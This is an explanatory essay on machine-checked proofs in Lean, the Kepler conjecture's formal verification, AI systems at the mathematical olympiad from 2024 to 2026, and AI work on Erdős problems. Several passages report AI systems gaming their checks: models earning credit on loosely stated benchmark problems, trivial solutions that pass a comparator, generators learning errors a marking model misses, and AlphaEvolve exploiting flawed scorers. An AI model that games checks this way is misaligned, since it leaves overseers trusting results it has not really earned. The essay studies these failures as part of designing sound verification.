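# Mathematics and formal proof: does cheap verification speed automation?

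## What a machine-checked proof is, and why cheap checking might matter

A mathematical proof derives a statement from axioms, which mathematicians take as given, and from statements they have already proved, with each step following from the ones before. Checking examples cannot prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even, because there are infinitely many pairs. A proof can cover every pair at once by using the fact that an even number is twice a whole number. We can write any two even numbers as 2k and 2m, where k and m are whole numbers. Their sum, 2k + 2m, equals 2(k + m), which is also twice a whole number.

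A machine-checked proof is such an argument written as code, in a language precise enough for a program to check every step. Mathematicians write and check these proofs in programs called proof assistants. The most widely used is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013.

Most published proofs are informal prose for experts, and their authors leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. A referee who wants to be sure a proof is correct has to fill in those steps and either trust or recheck every earlier paper the proof cites. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes the result as a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can verify everything that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust. But the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) remarks in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that some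 papers in even the best journals are wrong.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) describes it as 300 pages of text and three computer programs. The first program lists every pattern of neighbouring balls that a counterexample could contain, the second rules out the patterns one at a time, and the third proves about a thousand inequalities that the argument depends on.

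Hales submitted the work to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which assigned twelve referees. They found no mistakes. According to Cambridge University Press, they checked many parts carefully and everything seemed to work, but they lacked the time and energy to verify all of it. After four years, the panel declared itself 99 per cent sure, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales says the referees became exhausted and quit. The journal published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) notes that it did so without complete certification.

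Meanwhile, Hales had set out to check the proof without relying on referees. In 2003 he announced a project to write all of it, both text and programs, in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. An international team finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. They corrected hundreds of small errors and one more serious one. Hales rewrote much of the argument to suit formal checking, so the project verified the theorem through a new proof, and Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 original was free of error.

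The finished code takes far less work to check than it took to write. A laptop can process the main part in about five hours, and the slowest of the calculations takes about 5,000 processor-hours on rented machines. Anyone can repeat the check without understanding the proof. But the full cost of checking a result is the money, time and expert attention needed to decide whether it is right. For a proof that exists only in prose, this includes formalisation, the work of rewriting it for a proof assistant, which took 20 work-years for Kepler. AI systems have begun to do this rewriting, which researchers call autoformalisation. The Indian Express quotes Hales as saying in October 2026 that it "has become a practical reality in 2026".

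### One small theorem in Lean

Lean relies on a correspondence between logic and programming. In many programming languages, every value has a type. For example, 7 is a whole number and "seven" is a piece of text, and the compiler rejects a program that confuses them. Lean also treats a mathematical statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as a term (an expression) of that type. It therefore checks a proof by checking that the term has the type that represents the statement.

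The theorem about even numbers looks like this:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨k, hk⟩, ⟨m, hm⟩ => ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement. The variables a and b are natural numbers. The assumptions are that there exists (∃) a k with a equal to 2k and an m with b equal to 2m, and the conclusion is that there exists an n with a + b equal to 2n. The proof comes after the sign. The line that begins with `match` extracts k and m from the two assumptions. The last bracket supplies k + m as the required n, along with a proof that this n works. That proof uses `omega`, a Lean procedure that handles simple equations between whole numbers.

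Two parts of Lean then process the file. The elaborator, which is large and which users can extend, turns the shorthand into a fully explicit term, including whatever `omega` produced. The kernel, which is small, checks that this term has the type that the statement names, and Lean accepts the proof only if the check passes. If a fault in `omega` made it produce an invalid term, the kernel would reject it, just as it would reject an invalid proof that an AI system wrote by methods nobody can follow. Changing `k + m` to `k + m + 1` would make the file fail.

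A user who has no proof yet can write the word `sorry` after the `:=`. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning and lets later work build on it. This is useful and legitimate. For example, mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with `sorry` in place of its proof, and then formalise results that are conditional on it. A `sorry` hidden in a supposedly finished proof is a problem, because the theorem then depends on an unproved step.

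Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, which are deliberate assumptions. `propext` makes two statements equal when each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets a mathematician treat related objects as equal, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to be nonempty. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and a leftover `sorry` appears there as an additional axiom.

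Unlike this one, most theorems are proved using earlier results. Lean's users have been building a shared library, Mathlib, since 2017. By June 2026 it held more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to Lean's own presentation. Anyone can use its definitions and lemmas, so formalisation gets easier as the library grows. It can still have surprising gaps. He notes that in January 2026 Mathlib had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use routinely, because nobody had got round to adding it.

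### What a pass depends on

When Lean accepts a proof, we should believe the theorem only if Lean's kernel is sound, the proof rests on no hidden assumptions, and the formal statement means what its author intended.

Proof checkers are software, and Lean has had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false. A checker accepted such a proof in July 2026. The main defence is to recheck proofs with independently written checkers, such as nanoda, in the language Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean itself. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Since April 2026 a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, has run such checkers against each other, according to the history published by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Agreement between checkers greatly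 lowers the risk but does not eliminate it, since two programmers can make the same mistake.

Hidden assumptions are easier to check for, and a machine can do nearly all of the work with a tool called a comparator. The person who wants a theorem proved writes a short challenge file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and whoever claims to have a proof supplies a solution file. According to the documentation of Lean's *Comparator*, a pass guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, that it uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and that the kernel accepts it. A solution could keep the wording of a theorem but change a definition the theorem relies on, such as the definition of "even", so the comparator also compares every definition that the statement uses. It builds the solution inside a sandbox so that hostile code cannot tamper with the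 check. These guarantees hold only if the challenge file and the libraries it imports are trustworthy.

Someone still has to check what the challenge file means. A statement mismatch occurs when the formal statement differs from the intended claim, so a valid proof proves the wrong thing. Deleting "2 *" from the third line of the code above would produce one. The theorem would then claim only that a + b equals some number n, which is true of any two numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A reader would spot this slip at once in five lines of code, but might miss one in a statement that draws on hundreds of library definitions.

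Mismatches arise in practice without anyone intending them. *Construction-Verification* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses problems that ask for the minimum of a function. Earlier benchmarks phrased these as "prove that a minimum exists", and the researchers observed that language models frequently cited a general theorem without working out where the minimum lies. The proofs were valid, but the models got credit for solving a problem they had not solved. Yang and colleagues responded by requiring an explicit answer and then a proof about that answer. This requirement doesn't rule out trivial answers. The comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, where a solver fills the blank with the hypothesis itself and then proves that it is equivalent to itself. Such a solution passes, so the documentation requires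 a further check, possibly by a person.

To reduce this danger, the Kepler team stated the theorem as a count of points inside a large sphere, which removed the theory of volume from the statement and left readers much less to inspect. Hales still identifies one weak link, a translation done by hand. The team proved the classification of ball patterns in Isabelle, then translated its statement into HOL Light, where the rest of the proof uses it as a postulate. No program checked that the translation was faithful.

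A program can compare two formal statements, but it can't compare a statement with the intention behind it, because the intention is not formal. An AI model can read the code beside the prose and offer an opinion, which may be good but has the standing of a referee's opinion, not of a kernel check. In *Asking the Right Question*, the computer scientist Brando Miranda (2026) writes: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." The comparator leaves little for the human to check. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, describes the challenge file as an easy-to-inspect version of the theorem, and a person can read it in minutes even if the solution runs to millions of lines.

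### Two uses of a checker for AI

A proof checker can help train an AI system. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to success. The reward can come from human raters, but this is slow and only as reliable as the raters. It can also come from a test that a program runs. The Lean compiler has been called "the supreme verifier" for this purpose, since it can grade any number of attempted proofs without a mathematician. A flawed formal statement is especially harmful here, because training would reward the model for exploiting the flaw.

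The checker's other use comes after training, as a filter on finished results. A model proposes a thousand proofs, the checker discards those that fail, and nobody has to read the failures. Without such a filter, people have to read the wrong answers too. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, avoids this by requiring a single exact number as the answer to every question, so nobody has to read a proof to grade it. First Proof, a rival test that does ask for proofs, has ten problems per batch, against hundreds in FrontierMath, because human checking takes so much time. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, says in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* that the amount of AI one can profitably use before the output turns to slop is roughly proportional to how strict the verification is.

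The two uses are independent. A developer can use Lean to filter a model's results without using it in training, or the reverse. Evidence that one use speeds up research is not evidence about the other.

### Five steps of research

Checking is only one part of research. Someone has to choose a question, find a result, check it, and digest it, which means understanding it, explaining it and connecting it to the rest of the subject. The field then accepts the result as others publish it, teach it and build on it. These steps overlap, but they take different amounts of time and effort.

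Part of the time and effort spent on the Kepler conjecture is on record. The question was almost four centuries old when Hales turned his full effort to it in January 1994, and he had a proof in four and a half years. A fully certified proof took another sixteen. The machine checked a rewritten proof, not the 1998 original, which a journal had published in the meantime without complete certification. Mathematicians' understanding of the proof developed separately from its certification. Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* repeats the common complaint that a proof by exhaustive calculation may be right without helping anyone see why. It also reports that Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks this proof still led to new ideas, including later work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions.

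A proof checker does nothing directly for the other four steps. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University who has edited a journal, told the Simons Foundation that a journal asks whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. He said Lean has no bearing on the second question, since it will certify even a trivial fact such as 17 plus 18 equals 35. Some mathematicians think these other steps are the ones that matter. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the real product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue.

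Easy checking could still have large indirect effects. It can speed up the search for proofs by supplying rewards in training and by making it practical to try thousands of approaches and keep the few that work. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says that people can now generate thousands of theories for a problem and that the difficulty now lies in verifying and evaluating them. Mechanical checking takes over much of the verifying. That might remove the human bottleneck, in which case the time from a question to an understood and accepted answer should shrink roughly in step with the time needed to find a proof. Or it might only move the bottleneck, and correct proofs would then pile up until people could judge whether the statement was the right one, work out what the proof means, and decide whether the result matters.

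## The mathematical olympiad, 2024 to 2026: training with a proof checker and without one

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems in algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), geometry and number theory. Each solution earns up to seven points, mostly for the proof, for a maximum of 42. AI developers adopted the contest as a test of mathematical reasoning, and between 2024 and 2026 their systems went from a silver-medal score to claimed full marks.

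Some of these systems learned by writing proofs in Lean, while others write their proofs in ordinary prose. The olympiad is therefore a fair place to test a common explanation of the progress, that AI can learn mathematics because a formal checker can verify its proofs.

### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is the clearest case of a system that learned from a checker. Few people write mathematics in Lean, so a model that only imitates human Lean proofs has little to learn from. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) contrasts Lean with ordinary mathematical prose, where data are far more plentiful but models produce plausible steps that are wrong. AlphaProof got round the shortage of Lean data by writing its own proofs and learning from the ones that passed the checker.

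The company published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, and Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe the system step by step. To supply it with problems, Google DeepMind first fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from prose into Lean, which yielded about 80 million formal statements. The translations did not have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof could practise proving or disproving. Even a mistranslation that made a problem trivial should have done little harm, because the system gave priority to problems that it had failed to solve or had solved only sometimes.

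AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. A tactic is a command that changes what remains to be proved, such as `omega` in the theorem about even numbers. Lean runs each tactic and returns either the remaining goals or an error. A neural network ranks promising tactics and estimates how many steps are left. The program uses these rankings and estimates to search a tree of partial proofs. It mostly follows the branches that look closest to a proof, but also explores some it has rarely tried. Google DeepMind adapted this search from AlphaZero, its program that taught itself chess and Go.

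The reward is −1 for each step, so a ten-step proof scores −10 and shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that take three steps and eight steps, only the eight steps count. The network then trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted. This improves its ranking of tactics, so it can solve harder problems, which give it more proofs to learn from.

Before the network learned from Lean's feedback, Google DeepMind trained it on a large body of code and mathematical text, and then on human-written Lean proofs from libraries such as Mathlib. Chen and Jiang call the later stage, learning from Lean's feedback, the most crucial. They put that training at tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), far beyond the budget of a university department.

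AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. Problem 1 from 2024 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where the brackets mean "round down to a whole number". The number 2 works, because 2 + 4 + … + 2n equals n(n + 1), but 1 fails at n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. The answer is the even whole numbers, and the hard part is proving that nothing else works.

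When AlphaProof could not solve such a problem directly, a language model wrote a large set of variants of it. A variant of Problem 1 might ask only about whole numbers α. AlphaProof attempted the variants, learned from the proofs that the checker accepted, and returned to the original with a network tuned to that kind of problem. A checker seems hardest to replace at this step, because newly generated problems have no written solutions and hiring mathematicians to mark thousands of attempts during a contest would be impractical.

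### Silver in 2024

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither program solved either combinatorics problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected that year's problems, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules and gave all four full marks. The total of 28 points was one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

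The score overstates the system's performance in one respect, because the programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others. Wieser (2024), a member of the team, announced the result on the Lean community's forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied first. He asked whether one can claim a silver medal after three days on a problem, since the students would no doubt have solved far more with three days each. He also congratulated the team on beating everything that had come before.

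People also had to translate the contest problems into Lean. Google DeepMind had a model that could translate millions of problems for training, but a mistranslation that is harmless in training would ruin an exam attempt, because AlphaProof would spend three days proving the wrong theorem. Even for experts, the translation is easy to get wrong. Myers had written Lean statements of the shortlisted non-geometry problems before the contest, and he warned on the forum that a formal statement without a formal solution has a significant chance of containing mistakes. Automatic translation (autoformalisation) became practical only in 2026, two years after this contest, according to both He and Hales.

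The translators did not supply the answers, so AlphaProof had to find them. For Problem 1, the Lean statement left a blank for the set of numbers with the required property, and AlphaProof had to fill it in and then prove that the answer was correct. According to Gowers, as relayed by another forum member, the system generated many candidate answers and eliminated a lot of them with easy counterexamples.

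AlphaProof's proofs are valid but strange. The mathematician Floris van Doorn found that its solution to Problem 2 starts with a proof by induction on the number 12, before it introduces any variables. Induction proves a statement for every whole number by proving a base case and then showing that each case implies the next, so applying it to one fixed number is pointless. AlphaProof did the entire proof inside the base case, after which the rest was trivial. Lean experts on the team added comments to the published proofs so that people could follow them. Kim Morrison, another forum member, thought the style looked more like "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than like a model that had read human proofs, and worried a little about whether AI and human mathematicians would be able to understand each other.

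This follows from the reward, because Lean doesn't check whether a step is sensible and the penalty for length was evidently too weak to remove the silly ones. A checker can therefore make a system good at finding proofs but leave people with more work to understand them.

### Gold in 2025, in prose and in Lean

A year later, Google DeepMind entered the contest without Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that a version of Gemini read the official problems and wrote its proofs in prose, where AlphaProof had produced uncommented code. Working within the 4.5-hour time limit, it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. IMO coordinators marked its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the graders found them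 clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

OpenAI had announced its own result two days earlier. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, notes that both companies got the same score on the same five problems.

Other teams stayed with Lean and also did well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, achieved gold-medal performance on the same 2025 problems. Aristotle searches a tree of Lean proofs much as AlphaProof does, but it also has a component that reasons informally. The Chinese company ByteDance trained its Seed-Prover 1.5 to call tools as part of its reasoning. That version solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. Two other Lean systems, AxiomProver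 and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Aristotle has since been used on open research problems.

A system does not need a formal checker to write gold-level olympiad proofs. The evidence is strong at least for Google DeepMind's entry, because the IMO's coordinators confirmed that its answers were complete and correct. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the coordinators did not examine the system or how the company ran it.

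We can't conclude that dropping Lean cut the time from three days to 4.5 hours, because other things changed too. The language model was a year newer, and Google DeepMind also gave it a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Nor can we infer much about the amount of computation from the 4.5 hours, since the system explores many possible solutions in parallel and can do more work in the same time with more chips. Luong and Lockhart give no figure for the computing power. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, which would train the same model with and without a kernel on the same computing budget.

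Google DeepMind had also tried a system that worked in prose on the 2024 problems. It said the results "showed great promise" but gave no score. AlphaProof's success that year therefore does not show that the company had found prose unworkable. One of the difficulties AlphaProof overcame, a shortage of data, came from the decision to work in Lean.

### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's problems. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits RedNote with being first. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

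The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) attributes both AI scores to the companies and cites the official scoreboard for the human results. The companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that its rules for the test prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, also says that the two scores came from official marking.

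Four more perfect scores circulated at the same time, but they deserve less weight. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul, the markers were AI agents based on Claude, Anthropic's model. Das concluded that the best models had moved well past IMO mathematics. He may well be right, given the official gold of the year before, but marks from a model made by the same company as one of the entrants are weak evidence.

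Once several systems have full marks, the contest also stops being useful for comparing training methods, because a perfect score doesn't show whether a proof checker was involved.

### Rewards without a kernel

For its 2025 model, Google DeepMind says only that it used new reinforcement learning techniques that can draw on more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". It doesn't explain where the reward came from, or whether the theorem-proving data included proofs in Lean. In 2024, a member of the Lean forum guessed that Google would use AlphaProof's proofs to help train the next Gemini. If it did, a proof checker indirectly helped train the 2025 model, which writes its proofs in prose. The 2025 result shows that a model can do without a checker during the exam, but we don't know whether this model also trained without one.

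One way to reward a model without a kernel, using little compute, is to check only its final answer. For Problem 1, a program can compare the model's answer with "the even whole numbers" and reward a match. But a model could guess that answer after trying a few values of α and get the same reward as a model with a full proof. The method also fails for the many olympiad problems of the form "prove that", which have no final answer to compare.

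Another option is to have a model mark the proofs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. This is better evidence on the question than Google DeepMind's result because the source of the reward is public. One language model marks prose proofs against a rubric, and a second model checks the marker. The marks are the reward for a generator that writes, criticises and repairs proofs. DeepSeek claims gold-level performance on the 2025 IMO problems without a proof-checking kernel. If the marker had been easy to fool, training should have produced a model that writes convincing but wrong proofs, which should not get gold-level marks from a competent grader. However, the gold-level result is DeepSeek's own claim.

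A marking model and a kernel differ most on hard problems, as an invented example shows. Suppose a marker passes 95 per cent of correct proofs and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the generator's 10,000 attempts are correct, the marker passes 4,750 correct proofs and 250 wrong ones, so most of the rewards go to correct proofs. If the problems are so hard that only one attempt in a hundred is correct, the marker passes 95 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so more than four-fifths of the rewards go to wrong proofs. Training on those rewards teaches the generator to make the kind of mistake that the marker misses. Marking each proof several times would help if the marker's errors were independent, but copies of one model probably make many of the same errors.

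A kernel does not have this problem, soundness bugs aside, because it accepts the same proofs whether one attempt in two is correct or one in a million. This suits AlphaProof, which practises on problems it mostly fails to solve. It may also be why the checker matters less for olympiad problems than one would expect. By 2025 the best models could already solve most of them, and Buzzard had argued on the forum that a small, well-defined list of techniques is enough for all of them. So a marking model was usually given correct proofs, and people could test its marking on problems with known solutions. Open research problems have no known solutions to test against, and most attempts at them are wrong.

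## Open problems, 2025 and 2026: AI and the Erdős list

An open problem has no known solution to check an answer against. The open problems most often given to AI systems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, some with cash prizes that he paid himself. The questions were scattered across papers and letters until 2023, when Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a public website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems.

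Many Erdős problems take one line to state. Problem 242 is the conjecture that for every whole number n above 2, 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do better than in other parts of mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's library of open problems stated in Lean, and Bloom's list is one of the library's main sources. When an AI system attempts to prove one of these statements, a computer can check the proof.

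The problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have occupied a whole field for decades, while others had hardly any readers before Bloom posted them. The label "open" is also weak. According to Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

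### Open problems with published answers

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems site listed as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists them, along with ten more on which older papers had made progress. At the end of October the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. The search was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on some problems that others had already solved, but it did not involve a proof checker. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since that October, mostly through similar literature searches.

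Lean did play a part in problem 707, in the same month. The problem concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same difference. The set {1, 2, 4} is a Sidon set, and also a perfect difference set modulo 7, because its differences leave each remainder from 1 to 6 exactly once when divided by 7. Erdős asked whether every finite Sidon set sits inside some perfect difference set. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon published a counterexample with a Lean proof that ChatGPT had written. AI played no part in finding the counterexample, according to Feng and colleagues. Marshall Hall had already published a counterexample in passing in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. The Lean proof established that Alexeev and Mixon's counterexample was correct, but not whether their result was new, because almost none of the research literature exists in Lean.

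On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem found by a language model on its own. He and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained a proof of problem 333 from GPT-5.2. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

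Google DeepMind's system found a simple counterexample to Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's Lean system Aristotle, later found the same one. Someone then noticed that China's 2012 selection test for its IMO team had included a variant of the problem.

Mathematicians rarely announce a result that already exists, but this happened repeatedly with AI. Feng and colleagues think the reason is that the solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that it was an Erdős problem. A model can also reproduce an argument from its training data without attribution, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". A kernel can't detect this because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

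### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Feng and colleagues also ran the experiment that best separates correctness from usefulness. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they gave all 700 problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia writes its proofs in prose, and a language model inside it filters them. The filter left 212 answers that might be right. Mathematicians could not grade 12 of these, often because the question was too open-ended, and they graded the other 200 as follows:

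| Result of human grading | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |

Most of the 50 mismatches arose because the team had not told Aletheia which conventions the site uses, so it took a technical term in a different but legitimate sense. In other cases the site or Erdős had left something out, which made the problem too easy. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem that Bloom's site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated his own question.

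The team spent longer checking the literature and working out what each problem meant than checking whether the proofs were correct. This work cut the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five. If Aletheia had written its proofs in Lean, a kernel could have rejected the 137 wrong ones without any human grading. But the team noted that little of the literature exists in Lean, so a model would have fewer known results to build on, and that an expert would still have to decide whether a verified proof answered the intended question.

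Mismatches should also be more common among solved problems than among problems in general. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark built from conjectures in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, notes that a wrongly formalised conjecture is likely to be easier to resolve than a correctly formalised one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that a system resolves 30 of those 50 but only 19 of the 950 correct ones. Then only 5 per cent of the statements are wrong, but 61 per cent of the machine-checked results are for wrong statements.

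To help catch these errors, the Formal Conjectures library includes easy variants with known answers beside the open problems. If a system disproves a variant that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. Careful preparation also helps. A Google DeepMind team resolved 44 of the encyclopedia's conjectures in Lean, and a person who reviewed all 44 found no wrongly formalised statements.

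Proving even a reasonable formal statement may settle only part of a problem. The same team ran its agent on the 353 Lean statements for Erdős problems then in the library, and the agent resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) reviewed those nine in *FrontierMath Erdős* and found that they belong to seven problems, only four of which are unambiguously settled. The agent proved a variant of problem 138 and settled two of the three parts of problem 12.

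Problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up about 56 per cent of the numbers up to 1,999 but only 11 per cent of those up to 9,999. The share keeps swinging between roughly these values as the range grows, so the set has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, but no exact density. For part of problem 741, the agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. The two results can both be correct, so someone has to decide which version Erdős meant.

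### The first new results, and Tao's log

On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle translated the proof into Lean, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", in the spirit of the question as the site's community had reconstructed it.

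Price says he lacks the mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from language models, and without Lean the pair would have needed an expert to referee the proof. Experts still had to judge the proof's importance, and they did not rate it highly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes 728 as open but minor, and Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. Feng and colleagues think none of their own five new solutions would merit a research paper by itself. They single out problem 1051 as slightly non-trivial, and Aletheia and human mathematicians later generalised that solution into a full paper.

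More substantial results soon followed. In May 2026 a paper by Barreto, Price, Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and others resolved problem 1196, on sets in which no number divides another. Outside the Erdős list, AxiomProver produced a Lean proof of Fel's conjecture in early 2026 from a statement in ordinary prose. The conjecture concerns sets such as the amounts you can pay with coins worth 3 and 5, which include every whole number except 1, 2, 4 and 7. It gives a formula that links the missing numbers to algebraic properties of the set.

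Tao kept a public log of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) extracted these counts from its last state, which covers the period up to 30 June 2026:

| Entry in the log | Problems |
|---|---|
| Little human involvement, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| Little human involvement, comparable earlier work found afterwards | 24 |
| Little human involvement, built on earlier work already known | 37 |
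| Significant contributions from both people and AI | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Formalisation of a proof or result | 184 |

The log mixes full, partial, incorrect and unverified results, so not all 57 problems in the top row are solved. More of them may join the 24 in the row below, because an entry moves down whenever someone finds an older paper showing that the result wasn't new. Ignoring overlaps between the categories, about three in ten of the apparently original contributions had lost that status by June.

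The log cannot give a success rate either, because it doesn't record how many problems people tried. Success rates have to come from projects that published their failures. Aletheia answered the intended question for 13 of 700 problems, just under 2 per cent, or under 1 per cent counting only the apparently new answers. The agent that worked in Lean resolved nine of 353 statements, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

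Formalisation moved much faster. In September 2025, fewer than one in a hundred of the resolved problems on Bloom's site had a solution in Lean. By 17 October 2026, 313 of 576 did, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a site that tracks the database. The number of unresolved problems rose only from 640 to 645 over the same period, because Bloom added open problems about as fast as others were resolved.

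Bloom complains that people without much mathematical background now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system has written the proof, checked it and written it up. He says that nobody has read these papers or ever will. A Lean proof would show whether such a paper was right, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to read it.

### When a program can score the answer

Some open problems ask for an object that an ordinary program can test without a formal proof. One example is the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size. It is 12 in three dimensions, but nobody knows it in 11. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produced a list of positions for 593 balls in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A program can check the list by measuring the distances.

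In AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs that construct candidate objects, a scoring program written by people rates the objects, and the model modifies the best programs over many rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several. It also exploited flaws in the scorers. If a condition should hold at every point of a curve and the scorer tests only some of the points, AlphaEvolve may find a curve that breaks the condition between those points.

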